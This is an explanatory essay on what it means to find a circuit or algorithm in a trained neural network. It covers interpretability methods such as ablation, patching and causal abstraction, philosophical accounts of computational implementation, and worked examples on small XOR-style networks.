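# What counts as a program or circuit found in a trained neural network, and how to tell it from a pattern

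## What is claimed when someone reports a circuit or an algorithm in a network?

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, which are set during training by repeated small corrections. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies a trained network's internals to try to work out how it gets from input to output. Researchers report *features* (properties of the input, or intermediate results, that some part of the network represents), *circuits* (subgraphs of the computation that carry out some behaviour) and sometimes whole *algorithms* (sets of variables with rules for computing each from the others). The parts of a trained network aren't labelled, so the researchers choose which parts to report and how to describe them. Their description may be true of the computation, or it may only capture a *pattern*, a regularity in the network's internal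 values that the network doesn't use to produce its output.

### The parts of a network

A very small network is enough to fix most of the vocabulary. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The fixed numbers are the *weights*, which are 1 on each of the four connections from the inputs, and 1 and −2 on the two connections into y. (The −1 inside h2 is strictly a "bias", but people often count it as a weight.) The values of h1 and h2 are *activations*, which depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed. Each of h1 and h2 is a *neuron*, and together they form a *layer*, a group of neurons that all take their inputs from the previous stage. On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the output y is 0, 1, 1 and 0. This is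 the logical function XOR, "one or the other but not both".

Anyone can choose weights by hand for a network this size, but nobody does so for a network of practical size. Developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Chris Olah, who did much to start the field, has compared finding those mechanisms to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses the same comparison and defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

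Reverse engineering a trained network is like reverse engineering a compiled program, but only up to a point. A compiler turns source code, with its named variables and separate steps, into machine instructions that have lost most of the names. Someone who works backwards from those instructions may guess wrongly, but the guess is about a source text that a programmer wrote, usually to a specification of what the program was for. A trained network has no source text or specification, only training examples and a score that measured how well its outputs fitted them. If a researcher reports that a certain neuron holds "the number of names seen so far", there is no original variable for that name to match, so only facts about the network itself can make the claim true.

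Language models are mostly *transformers*, which have more kinds of parts. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. A layer contains a block of ordinary neurons, usually abbreviated MLP, and a set of *attention heads*. An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weight for each earlier position and bringing over a transformed copy of the information there according to that weight. At the end, the model turns the numbers at the last position into *logits*, one score for each token that could come next. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is often used in this kind of research, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

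A standard test case is a task for GPT-2 small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called indirect object identification, or IOI, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and things, and scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A short algorithm could do the task by collecting the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues made the further claim that GPT-2 small runs this algorithm, using 26 attention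 heads.

Features are harder to identify than heads or neurons because the architecture does not define them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found many neurons that each seemed to stand for one thing, but also one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Researchers call neurons like this one polysemantic. Because of them, "feature" often means a *direction*, a weighted combination of many neurons' activations, and researchers have to find the right combination.

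### Ablation and patching

To learn what a part does, researchers intervene on it by setting its value by hand and letting the rest of the computation run. *Ablation*, the crudest intervention, aims to switch the part off, but researchers must choose what value counts as "off". The two common choices are 0 and the part's average activation, and they can leave the network computing different functions. In the little XOR network, suppose y counts as "true" when it is above one half. Setting h1 to 0 leaves y = −2·h2, which is never true, so the network is right on two of the four inputs. Setting h1 to its average activation, 1, leaves y = 1 − 2·h2, which is true on everything except (1,1), so the network is right on three.

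Wang and colleagues preferred averages to zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, later parts of a network may rely on the average as a constant, and zeros gave them noisy results. They averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. The average then keeps the information about grammar but loses the information about which name plays which role. This kind of ablation measures what a part contributes compared with those sentences, and a different reference set could give a different result.

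*Activation patching*, called an interchange intervention in the causal literature, replaces a part's value with the one it takes on another input. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". The experimenter stores one activation from the Italian prompt, inserts it into the run on the French prompt, and checks whether the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". If it does, that activation carries something that causes the two outputs to differ. Patching doesn't detect what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. A variant called path patching inserts the value only along the route from one part to another, which isolates a single connection.

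Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, put all of this in one formula, the indirect effect of a part z:

IE = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2))

Here x is the input and m is a measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits. The part has the value z1 when the network runs undisturbed, and "do" means that the experimenter has forced it to z2. In ablation, z2 is zero or an average; in patching, it comes from another run. The formula leaves open the measure, the inputs and the replacement value, and anyone who reports that "this head matters" has chosen all three.

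### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim about a part of a network is that its activation correlates with some property of the input. Researchers usually test this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read the property off the activations. Probes succeed easily, even on activations that don't affect the output. For example, if the XOR network had a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1), with a weight of 0 on its connection to y, a probe on h3 would recover x1 without error. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want researchers to use probes only to suggest hypotheses, and then to check those hypotheses with interventions.

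A causal claim is stronger. It means that changing the part changes the output, which is true of both h1 and h2. This shows that each part matters on these inputs and for this measure, but it doesn't show what the part does.

The strongest claim is algorithmic: the network computes its answer by following specified rules on specified variables, each of which is assigned to some part of the network. An example is "these heads find the repeated name, and those use the result to exclude it." This can be false even if the causal claim "these heads matter for IOI" is true of every head involved.

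*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) says the research community moved in order from asking whether a property is encoded, to whether a component causes a behaviour, to what algorithm links input and behaviour. However, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers still often report purely associational evidence in causal language. Suppose a model has answered a prompt it should have refused, and an experimenter finds a change to its activations that would have produced a refusal. By the same paper's standard, this finding supports a claim about that run but not about other prompts, unless the experimenter also has a model of the mechanism.

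A reader cannot tell from the word "circuit" alone which of the three claims is being made. Olah and colleagues, who gave the word its present use, meant a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Their best example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that they called curve detectors, and they gave seven arguments for the name. The pictures that excite one of these neurons most show curves at the expected angle, which is correlational evidence. An image that a computer optimises to excite the neuron turns out to be full of curves, which shows that curves cause the neuron to fire but not what the network then does with the result. A curve detector also has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, and these weights are laid out along a curve, so the neuron checks for a matching piece of curve at each point. The team set weights by hand on this principle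 and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. This is good evidence for a claim about an algorithm, because someone who had misunderstood the mechanism would probably have failed to rebuild it.

Later writers use the word "circuit" for different things. For Wang and colleagues, the nodes are parts of the model such as attention heads, and a circuit is the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They note that this is coarser than the earlier definition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also requires causal responsibility. The developmental review uses the word for a computational graph that a human can understand, which is close to an algorithm. At the other extreme, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, count any subgraph with a path from input to output as a circuit. They distinguish the circuit, which is where the computation happens,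 from the algorithm, which is what the computation is. This distinction matters in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that examples of a single task can run through different mechanisms, which the usual search merges into one circuit. Such a circuit can be causally responsible for the task and still contain several algorithms. Researchers can also claim an algorithm without identifying a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as finite-state automata, machines that step between a fixed number of states as they read.

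Circuit claims rely on correlation mostly in their labels. In a circuit diagram, the arrows may rest on careful patching while the names of the boxes rest on the few texts that activated each box most. Sharkey and colleagues class the latter evidence as correlational and note that it yields plausible stories even for arbitrarily chosen directions. They also call satisfying formal definitions of a *feature* elusive. They criticize circuit research on other grounds, saying that researchers choose tasks based on human ideas of what counts as a task, then divide the network into units that may not be its natural ones. But if circuits consist of features, as in the original definition, then the lack of a satisfying definition of a feature also leaves circuits without one.

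### One network, two algorithms

These troubles arise even in a small network with nothing hidden. The XOR network has only two neurons, yet there are two natural ways to read it. In the first, h1 computes OR (it is above zero when at least one input is 1), h2 computes AND, and the output is "OR and not AND". In the second, h1 counts the ones among the inputs, and the output is the count minus twice AND. Both give XOR on all four input combinations.

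An interchange intervention can pull them apart. Run the network on (1,1), where h1 is 2, and copy that value into a run on (1,0), where h2 is 0. Now y = 2 − 0 = 2. If h1 means OR, the copy should have changed nothing, since OR is true of both inputs, and the output should have stayed at 1. If h1 is a count, the output should be 2. So the count reading wins, provided that the exact value of y matters. If y only has to be above or below one half, both readings predict "true" and both are right. The same holds for every combination of values that patching can produce:

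| h1 | h2 | y | y above ½? | "OR and not AND" | How the combination arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | false | input (0,0) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | true | input (0,1) or (1,0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | no | false | input (1,1) |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | yes | true | only by intervention |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | no | false | only by intervention |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | no | false | only by intervention |

With a thresholded output, no swap of these two neurons can favour one reading over the other. With an exact output, half the rows favour the count. That may be weak evidence, because "count minus twice AND" nearly restates the network's own formula in words, and a description that copies the formula can hardly mispredict the output. A defender of "OR and not AND" could add that 2 is not an answer to an XOR question, and that the network never produces it without a swap. So the algorithmic claim is incomplete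 until someone specifies which differences in the output matter. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations in small networks they had trained on XOR, so the ambiguity is not limited to hand-chosen weights.

### A chip whose design was known

A trained network comes with no known correct explanation to check findings against, so it is hard to say how far the usual methods can be trusted. Neuroscience has the same difficulty, and Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, got around it by applying the field's methods to something people already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip's silicon and simulated all 3,510 of its transistors accurately enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the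 chip's "behaviours" and studied it as a laboratory would study an animal's brain.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an analysis of a chip's wiring, followed by lesions, the neuroscientist's version of ablation. Each lesion forced one transistor to stay on, and the test was whether a game still got as far as drawing its first frame. For 1,565 transistors the lesion made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them and 186 for exactly one. (These counts add up to one more than the chip has.) Even if Donkey Kong is the only game that needs a particular transistor, calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake. Transistors make up simple devices such as adders, which any program may use, and one game happened to need a device that the others did not. The lesions correctly identify which transistors a game needs,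 but they don't show that those transistors are specific to that game. Similarly, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that ablating a language model's circuit for one task can harm an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit does, although circuits at the level of single neurons proved much more specific.

The correlational methods did no better. Jonas and Kording show five transistors whose switching rates closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, just as cells in the visual system track features of an image, but these transistors have no direct role in setting brightness. A statistical summary of the activity of all the transistors gave six components, some of which matched real signals in the chip, including its clock and the line that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals matter to the chip's operation, but finding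 them did little to explain how it processes information. Granger causality, a method for inferring influence from time series, identified some connections correctly but missed others, including the obvious effect of the accumulator on the registers during the game Pitfall.

These verdicts were possible only because the chip's design was known. A student of electrical engineering can explain that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, has the arithmetic unit operate on the registers, stores the result and starts again. Compared with that explanation, the lesion map and the brightness curves are plainly not an account of how the chip works. Without it, they would have looked like discoveries, since the paper's own comparison shows that they closely resemble published results about brains.

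Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a processor to a brain, and a trained network is different from both. They also concede that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect any. Interpretability researchers can do some of this, since they choose the inputs and often start from a guess about the algorithm. Like Jonas and Kording, they have complete access to the system they study. They can inspect and change every value in a network, as Jonas and Kording could with every transistor in the simulated chip, but that access did not prevent the mistakes in the chip study.

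Sharkey and colleagues describe how researchers can test a method on a known algorithm by compiling a simple program directly into a network's weights and seeing whether the method recovers it. If the method fails, there is little reason to believe in an algorithm it finds in GPT-2. Success is limited evidence that the method works on trained networks, because training may arrange weights quite differently from a compiler.

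## When does any physical system run a program?

If a researcher compiles a program into a network's weights, the network surely runs that program, but it is hard to say what makes this true. An answer has to relate the program, which is a list of states and rules, to the changing voltages or chemicals in a physical object such as a chip or a brain. Philosophers took up the problem because of *computational functionalism*, the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program, whatever the hardware. That theory needs an account of *implementation*, the relation between a program and a system that really runs it. An early and influential account was so easy to satisfy that it implied a rock runs almost any program.

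### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The philosopher Hilary Putnam put forward that account in the 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls it the "simple mapping account." It requires a mapping from the system's physical states to the program's states, with the physical changes matching the program's steps. If the program goes from s1 to s2, any physical state that maps to s1 must be followed next by one that maps to s2. A laptop meets this condition because engineers map ranges of voltage to 0 and 1, and the voltages change as the program requires.

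In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam himself argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, which is a machine described completely by a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the proof and takes it apart. A shortened version goes like this:

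1. Watch a rock for four minutes. Let p1 be the set of exact physical conditions it passes through in the first minute, p2 the set for the second, and so on up to p4.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same condition twice, because light and gravity from outside keep disturbing it. So p1, p2, p3 and p4 don't overlap.
3. Choose a program, for example the one with the rules "A goes to B" and "B goes to A".
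4. Define A as "p1 or p3" and B as "p2 or p4".
5. The rock has now gone through A, B, A, B, exactly as the program requires.

The method works for any program. If the program goes through states A, B, C, C, then A corresponds to the rock's physical state p1, B to p2, and C to "p3 or p4". A longer run only requires dividing the time into thinner slices. If having a mind consists in running the right program, as functionalism holds, then the rock has a mind. Putnam concluded that functionalism was wrong.

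This version covers only automata without inputs or outputs. For automata that have them, Putnam made the weaker claim that a system with the right output for each input implements every automaton that gives those outputs for those inputs. Chalmers uses an example to show why even this claim is startling. One machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives, while another does a long calculation to determine whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. By Putnam's argument, anything that implements the first machine also implements the second. An algorithm would then be nothing more than input-output behaviour, and it would make no sense to ask which of several algorithms a system uses.

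The idea that ordinary objects might run programs is older than Putnam's proof. Ian Hinckfuss had suggested that a pail of water contains so much microscopic activity that it might, by chance, run a human's program for a moment. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, said that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He gave no proof, and he conceded that a tighter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall.

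A tighter definition would not answer Searle's main objection. A carburettor is defined by the physical effect it produces, which limits what it can be made of. A computer is defined as anything whose states count as 0s and 1s, and Searle held that they count as such only for an observer who treats them that way. If he is right, no physical fact about a brain could make it a computer, and presumably no physical fact about a network could make it run an algorithm.

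### Runs that did not happen

Some critics object that "p1 or p3" is not a natural physical state. Chalmers doesn't rely on this, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude it. He objects instead that Putnam's mapping copies a single run, while a program also determines what would happen on other runs. He therefore reads the condition as a claim about what would happen however the system got into a given state.

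The rock fails this condition in two ways. First, its actual transitions are unreliable, since a passing cloud could have put it in a state other than p2. Second, Putnam's mapping covers only the states that come up on a particular run, but a program usually has rules for other states too. If the program also has the rule "C goes to D", there must be a physical state that stands for C and would lead to one that stands for D.

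Chalmers then shows that adding two small parts to the rock repairs both failures. A *clock* goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial* stays in whatever position someone puts it, such as a mark on the rock's surface. The notation [i, j] means that the clock is at i and the dial is at j. With the dial at 1, the states [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on stand for the program's actual run. If C never comes up on that run, [1,2] can stand for C, [2,2] for D, and so on, until every state of the program has a physical counterpart. Then if the system *were* in C, it would go to D. Almost any physical object contains a clock and a dial, so almost any object implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers attributes this result to the automata, which can do little more than follow a fixed path until it loops.

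Inputs make the condition harder to meet, because the next state now depends on both the present state and the input, while a clock ticks the same way whatever the input. But a system with a dial can still meet the condition if it has an *input memory*, a part that ends up in a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. For example, a system that merely stores its inputs implements a program that tracks whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s, under a mapping that sends stored lists such as "1, 0, 1" to "even" and lists such as "1, 0, 0" to "odd". Every condition about other possible inputs holds, although the system never counts anything and whoever defines the mapping has to do the counting. So the machine that always outputs 0 does implement the prime tester, provided that it also keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial. Chalmers found this counterintuitive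 but saw no way to avoid it for automata of this kind, and a theorem about neural networks has a similar implication.

In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith summarises a 2009 article of his as a study of the charge that functional descriptions either apply trivially to any complex system or amount to descriptions of behaviour. The input memory nearly proves the second half of that charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he responds by reviving the complaint about unnatural states and requiring that the physical states a mapping groups together be physically similar. This would exclude "p1 or p3", but the requirement still needs a standard for how similar the states must be.

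### States with parts

Chalmers's own solution was to use a different kind of program, the *combinatorial-state automaton* (CSA), whose state is a list of components [S1, S2, ..., Sn], each with its own set of possible values. The rules give each component's next value as a function of the whole list and the inputs. To implement a CSA, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and each region needs its own mapping to that component's values. Every combination of values, whether or not it ever occurs, must lead to the combination the rules require.

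This rules out the simple input memory. Suppose a CSA has two components, each 0 or 1, and one of its rules sets the first component to the XOR of the two. Suppose also that the would-be implementation has two regions, each of which only adds the latest input to its own stored list. If we change the second region from a list that stands for 0 to a list that stands for 1, and leave the first region alone, the first component's next value should flip under the rule. But the second region doesn't affect the first, so the first region's next state is what it would have been without the change, and the mapping fails. In effect, we are intervening on one part of the system to see whether another part responds as the program requires. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take Chalmers's idea further and define implementation by causal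 abstraction, a relation in which matching interventions on a detailed causal model and a simpler one have matching effects.

Chalmers himself pointed out that the CSA condition still admits some false implementations. If every region copies the stored lists of all the regions at each step, every region's state depends on everything that came before, and a suitable mapping exists again. With three regions, the lists triple in length at every step and are about 5 × 10^47 times longer after 100 steps. No such system could exist in practice, but Chalmers thought that even an imaginary one should not count as an implementation. He suggested requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each rule, or that each part be causally relevant, but left the details open.

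The condition may also exclude too much. Computers with virtual memory move a variable's value from place to place, so the variable has no region of its own. A feature that is a direction across many neurons has no region of its own either, since other features can share those neurons. But Chalmers also proved that the requirement of separate parts can't simply be dropped. If an arbitrary mapping of the system's total state can define each component, any system that implements the corresponding automaton without parts will implement the CSA too. Finding variables in overlapping sets of neurons therefore requires a weaker condition of independence to replace separate regions, and Chalmers did not supply one.

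Chalmers agrees with Searle that an observer can choose among several descriptions of the same system, because most systems implement more than one automaton. He denies that this makes implementation a matter of interpretation. Whether a given system implements a particular complex CSA is still a matter of fact, and the wall almost certainly doesn't implement Wordstar. I think he is right about the wall, but his answer is less helpful to anyone who wants to know *the* program that a system runs.

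Other philosophers accept that mappings are easy to find. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, keeps the simple mapping account but gives up the claim that running the right program is enough for a mind. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even if everything implements everything, a claim about a particular system is far from trivial once the context fixes how to regard it as a computer. Jack Copeland similarly objected that Putnam chose the program first and then divided up the rock's states to fit it. A modeller should fix the mapping first and then test whether the program predicts what the system does next.

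### Representation and function

Chalmers's condition leaves many systems with several programs at once, and some philosophers want a further requirement to choose between them. Consider a device with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at low, medium or high voltage. The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium in every other case. Engineers could group the voltages in two ways:

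| Grouping | Output is 1 when | Function |
|---|---|---|
| low = 0; medium and high = 1 | at least one input is 1 | OR |
| low and medium = 0; high = 1 | both inputs are 1 | AND |

Both descriptions hold for every possible input, so we cannot use a condition about inputs that did not occur to choose between them. Cases like this, in which one system implements different automata at once, are central to Shagrir's work.

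One way to choose is to ask what the voltages represent. If the device's high voltage represents "danger" and the other two represent "no danger", it computes AND. Jerry Fodor summed up this *semantic* account in the slogan "no computation without representation". Shagrir writes in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that laptops and nervous systems compute because of their semantic properties, which rocks and stomachs lack.

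The Stanford Encyclopedia raises two objections to the semantic account. First, the mathematical theory of computation, from which the notion came, doesn't require symbols to stand for anything. Second, not every use of representations is a computation (playing back a recorded speech presumably isn't), and picking out the ones that are may already require a way to identify computations without appealing to meaning. The account may also be circular because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, what an internal state represents often depends on its role in the algorithm. When it does, a researcher can't first find out what an attention head represents and then use that to settle which algorithm the network runs.

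Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic* account requires a function instead. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose organised parts have the function of processing "vehicles" (such as strings of digits) according to rules that respond to differences between portions of the vehicles. The rules must not depend on any particular material. A stomach has a function, but what it does depends on the chemistry of food, so it doesn't compute. In The Brains Blog's *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), Piccinini grants that most computations manipulate representations but denies that any have to. A reader, Eric Thomson, asked whether any biological system has a function but doesn't process vehicles according to such a rule, which is a fair question about how much the definition excludes.

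We can assign functions fairly easily to artefacts, because they have designers, and to organs, because they have an evolutionary history. It is harder to do this for a trained language model. Training rewards the whole model for predicting the next token, so that is plausibly the model's function, but it is much less clear that training also gives each attention head a separate function.

### Errors and the intended program

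People who disagree about what a system computes often mix up three levels of description, which the vision scientist David Marr separated in *Vision* (1982) using the example of a cash register. The *computational* level covers what the register does and why. It adds prices, and addition is appropriate because, for instance, the order in which goods reach the till shouldn't affect the total. The level of *representation and algorithm* covers how it adds, perhaps by writing numbers in decimal and carrying from right to left. The level of *hardware implementation* covers the gears or transistors.

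The two readings of the XOR network, "OR and not AND" and "count minus twice AND", agree at Marr's top and bottom levels and differ only in the middle. Marr's scheme makes it clear where they disagree, but it doesn't supply a test of which is true. (He used "implementation" for the bottom level itself. For Chalmers it is the relation between a physical system and a program, and so it connects Marr's bottom level to the one above.)

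Even the top level is open to doubt. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke defined a function called *quus*. If x and y are both below 57, x quus y is x + y. Otherwise it is 5. In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she always meant quus, so the answer should be 5. Her past sums all fit both functions. Kripke asked what fact about her makes the sceptic wrong.

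Even if she was always disposed to answer 125, that doesn't settle which function she meant, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If whatever she would answer defined the function, she could never get a sum wrong.

The same problem arises for machines. Suppose an adding machine has a worn part that makes it print 5 whenever either number being added is 57 or more. It could be adding badly or computing quus perfectly. Chalmers's conditions don't settle which, because they concern what the machine would do, and a worn machine would print 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about causal accounts in general: on these accounts, a computer that malfunctions while computing a function f counts as computing some other function g. On the mechanistic account, the worn machine has failed to add, because its function is to add. Kripke thought that a machine malfunctions only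 relative to what its designer intended, and the sceptic can ask the same question about the designer's intentions.

Looking inside the machine answers part of the question, because two machines can print the same numbers using different mechanisms. One might compare each number with 57 and switch to a separate routine, while another has a chain of adding gears with a broken tooth. But inspection alone won't show that the broken tooth is a *fault* and the comparison isn't, because that takes a standard from outside the machine.

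This problem arises in practice with GPT-2 small, which occasionally ranks the wrong name first in the indirect-object task. It may run the "discard the repeated name" algorithm but sometimes run it incorrectly, or it may run a messier algorithm that produces those wrong answers even when it runs correctly. The task defines which answers are wrong, but researchers have to trace how the network produced them to find out whether the errors come from interference with the proposed algorithm or from a different rule.

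### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) proposes a standard that requires neither a designer nor a meaning. By this standard, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it item by item, whether or not anybody has found that description. If 1,000 symbols alternate between 0 and 1, listing them takes 1,000 bits, and "repeat 01 five hundred times" is far shorter. If 10 of the symbols are wrong, the rule plus a list of exceptions is still much shorter, because giving the position of each exception takes about 10 bits, or 100 bits in all. If a coin toss decides every symbol, about half of them will break the rule, and almost certainly no other description will be much shorter than the full list. Dennett also held that two people can see different patterns in the same data, one simpler but with more exceptions, and that both patterns can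 be real.

This standard separates patterns from noise and rules out Putnam's rock. Saying that the rock went through A, B, A, B doesn't shorten a description of its molecules, because A can't be defined without describing p1 and p3 separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a similar restriction proposed by Millhouse (2019), which favors mappings that need the shortest program to turn a physical description into a computational one.

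But a rock can also have a real pattern without running a program. The encyclopedia describes one that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 are mapped to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock alternates like a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input. The temperature pattern has a short description, one degree warmer at each step, and the mapping is short too. The rock still isn't running the NOT gate's program, because if someone brought it to temperature T in the evening, it might well cool down instead of going on to T+1.

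A pattern inside a network can pass Dennett's test just as easily. In the XOR network, the spare neuron h3 copies x1. The rule "h3 equals x1" has no exceptions, and its few words can replace a million values recorded over a million inputs. The pattern is real by Dennett's standard, but h3 has no effect on the output, so the pattern plays no part in how the network gets its answer.

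## What would it take, formally, for a network to implement an algorithm?

To exclude regularities that don't affect the output, like the spare neuron in the XOR network, a definition of implementation has to specify what happens when someone changes part of the network. Causal abstraction does this by comparing the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. The main difficulty is deciding which changes to the network correspond to which changes to the algorithm.

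### Causal models

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a set of possible values, and its mechanism is a function that computes its value from other variables. A neural network already has this form, with neurons as the variables and formulas such as h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) as the mechanisms. For a brain, somebody would first have to write the causal model. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that any precise claim about what the brain computes would be a claim about that model.

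Their running example is an algorithm that compares two pairs of binary inputs, A1 with A2 and A3 with A4:

B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

C is 1 ("yes") when both pairs match or both pairs differ. On the input (1,1,1,0) the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so C is 0 ("no").

Intervening on a causal model means replacing some of its mechanisms. A *hard intervention* replaces a mechanism with a constant. If someone fixes B2 at 1, C no longer depends on A3 and A4, and it equals 1 exactly when A1 equals A2. An *interchange intervention* is a hard intervention whose constant comes from running the model on another input. The original input is called the *base*, and the input that supplies the constant is called the *source*.

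### Matching interventions

The central condition is a single equation:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level model (the network) and H is the high-level model (the algorithm). The letter i stands for an intervention on the network, L_i for the network under that intervention, and Run(L_i) for the values of all its variables after it runs. The function τ (tau) translates the network's values into values for the algorithm's variables, and ω (omega) translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

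The equation compares two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a set of values for the algorithm. On the left, we run the altered network and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the altered algorithm. Both must give the same answer for every intervention that has a translation. Choosing an input counts as an intervention, so the condition also covers ordinary runs.

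Some network states and interventions may have no translation. But every state of the algorithm must be the translation of at least one network state, or the algorithm could include states that nothing in the network represents.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced a version of this condition in 2017 and called it "exact transformation". It leaves the relation between the two models' variables largely open, and in 2019 Beckers and Halpern described a stricter relation, *constructive abstraction*. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of low-level variables, no two groups overlap, and the values in a group determine the value of the algorithm's variable. The description omits low-level variables that belong to no group. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025), the source of this history, traces the underlying idea back at least to Iwasaki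 and Simon (1994) and notes that some exact transformations are not constructive abstractions.

The groups and their readings also determine ω, so the analyst doesn't choose it separately. An intervention on the network translates to "set B2 to 1" only if it sets B2's group to values that are read as 1. Changing only half of the group usually has no translation.

### A network that compares two pairs

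Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that implements the pair-comparing algorithm. It has four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)

k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)

The network answers "yes" when y is 0 and "no" when y is above 0. (The preprint gives the last two weights as +0.99. With plus signs the network would wrongly answer "no" when both pairs differ, so the signs should be negative, as they are in the formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction*.)

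With binary inputs, h1 + h2 is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. The network therefore has only four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | h1 + h2 | h3 + h4 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| matches | differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| differs | matches | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| differs | differs | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

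Three operations turn this network into the algorithm, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that the same three suffice for any alignment of this kind. The first leaves out variables, in this case k1 to k4. The second merges variables, so that h1 and h2 become B1, and h3 and h4 become B2. The third merges values. For B2, (0,0) means "matches", while (1,0) and (0,1) both mean "differs". Merging values discards detail that makes no difference to the effect. The philosopher Stephen Yablo's example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because a target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

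An interchange intervention tests the alignment. Take (1,1,1,0) as the base and (0,0,1,1) as the source:

1. On the base, h1 to h4 are (0,0,1,0), k1 to k4 are (0,1,0,1), and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The network answers "no".
2. On the source, h1 to h4 are all 0.
3. Copy h3 and h4 from the source into the run on the base. Now h1 to h4 are all 0, so y is 0 and the answer changes to "yes".
4. In the algorithm, B1 is 1 and B2 is 0 on the base, so C is 0. Copying B2 = 1 from the source makes C equal to 1, which is also "yes".

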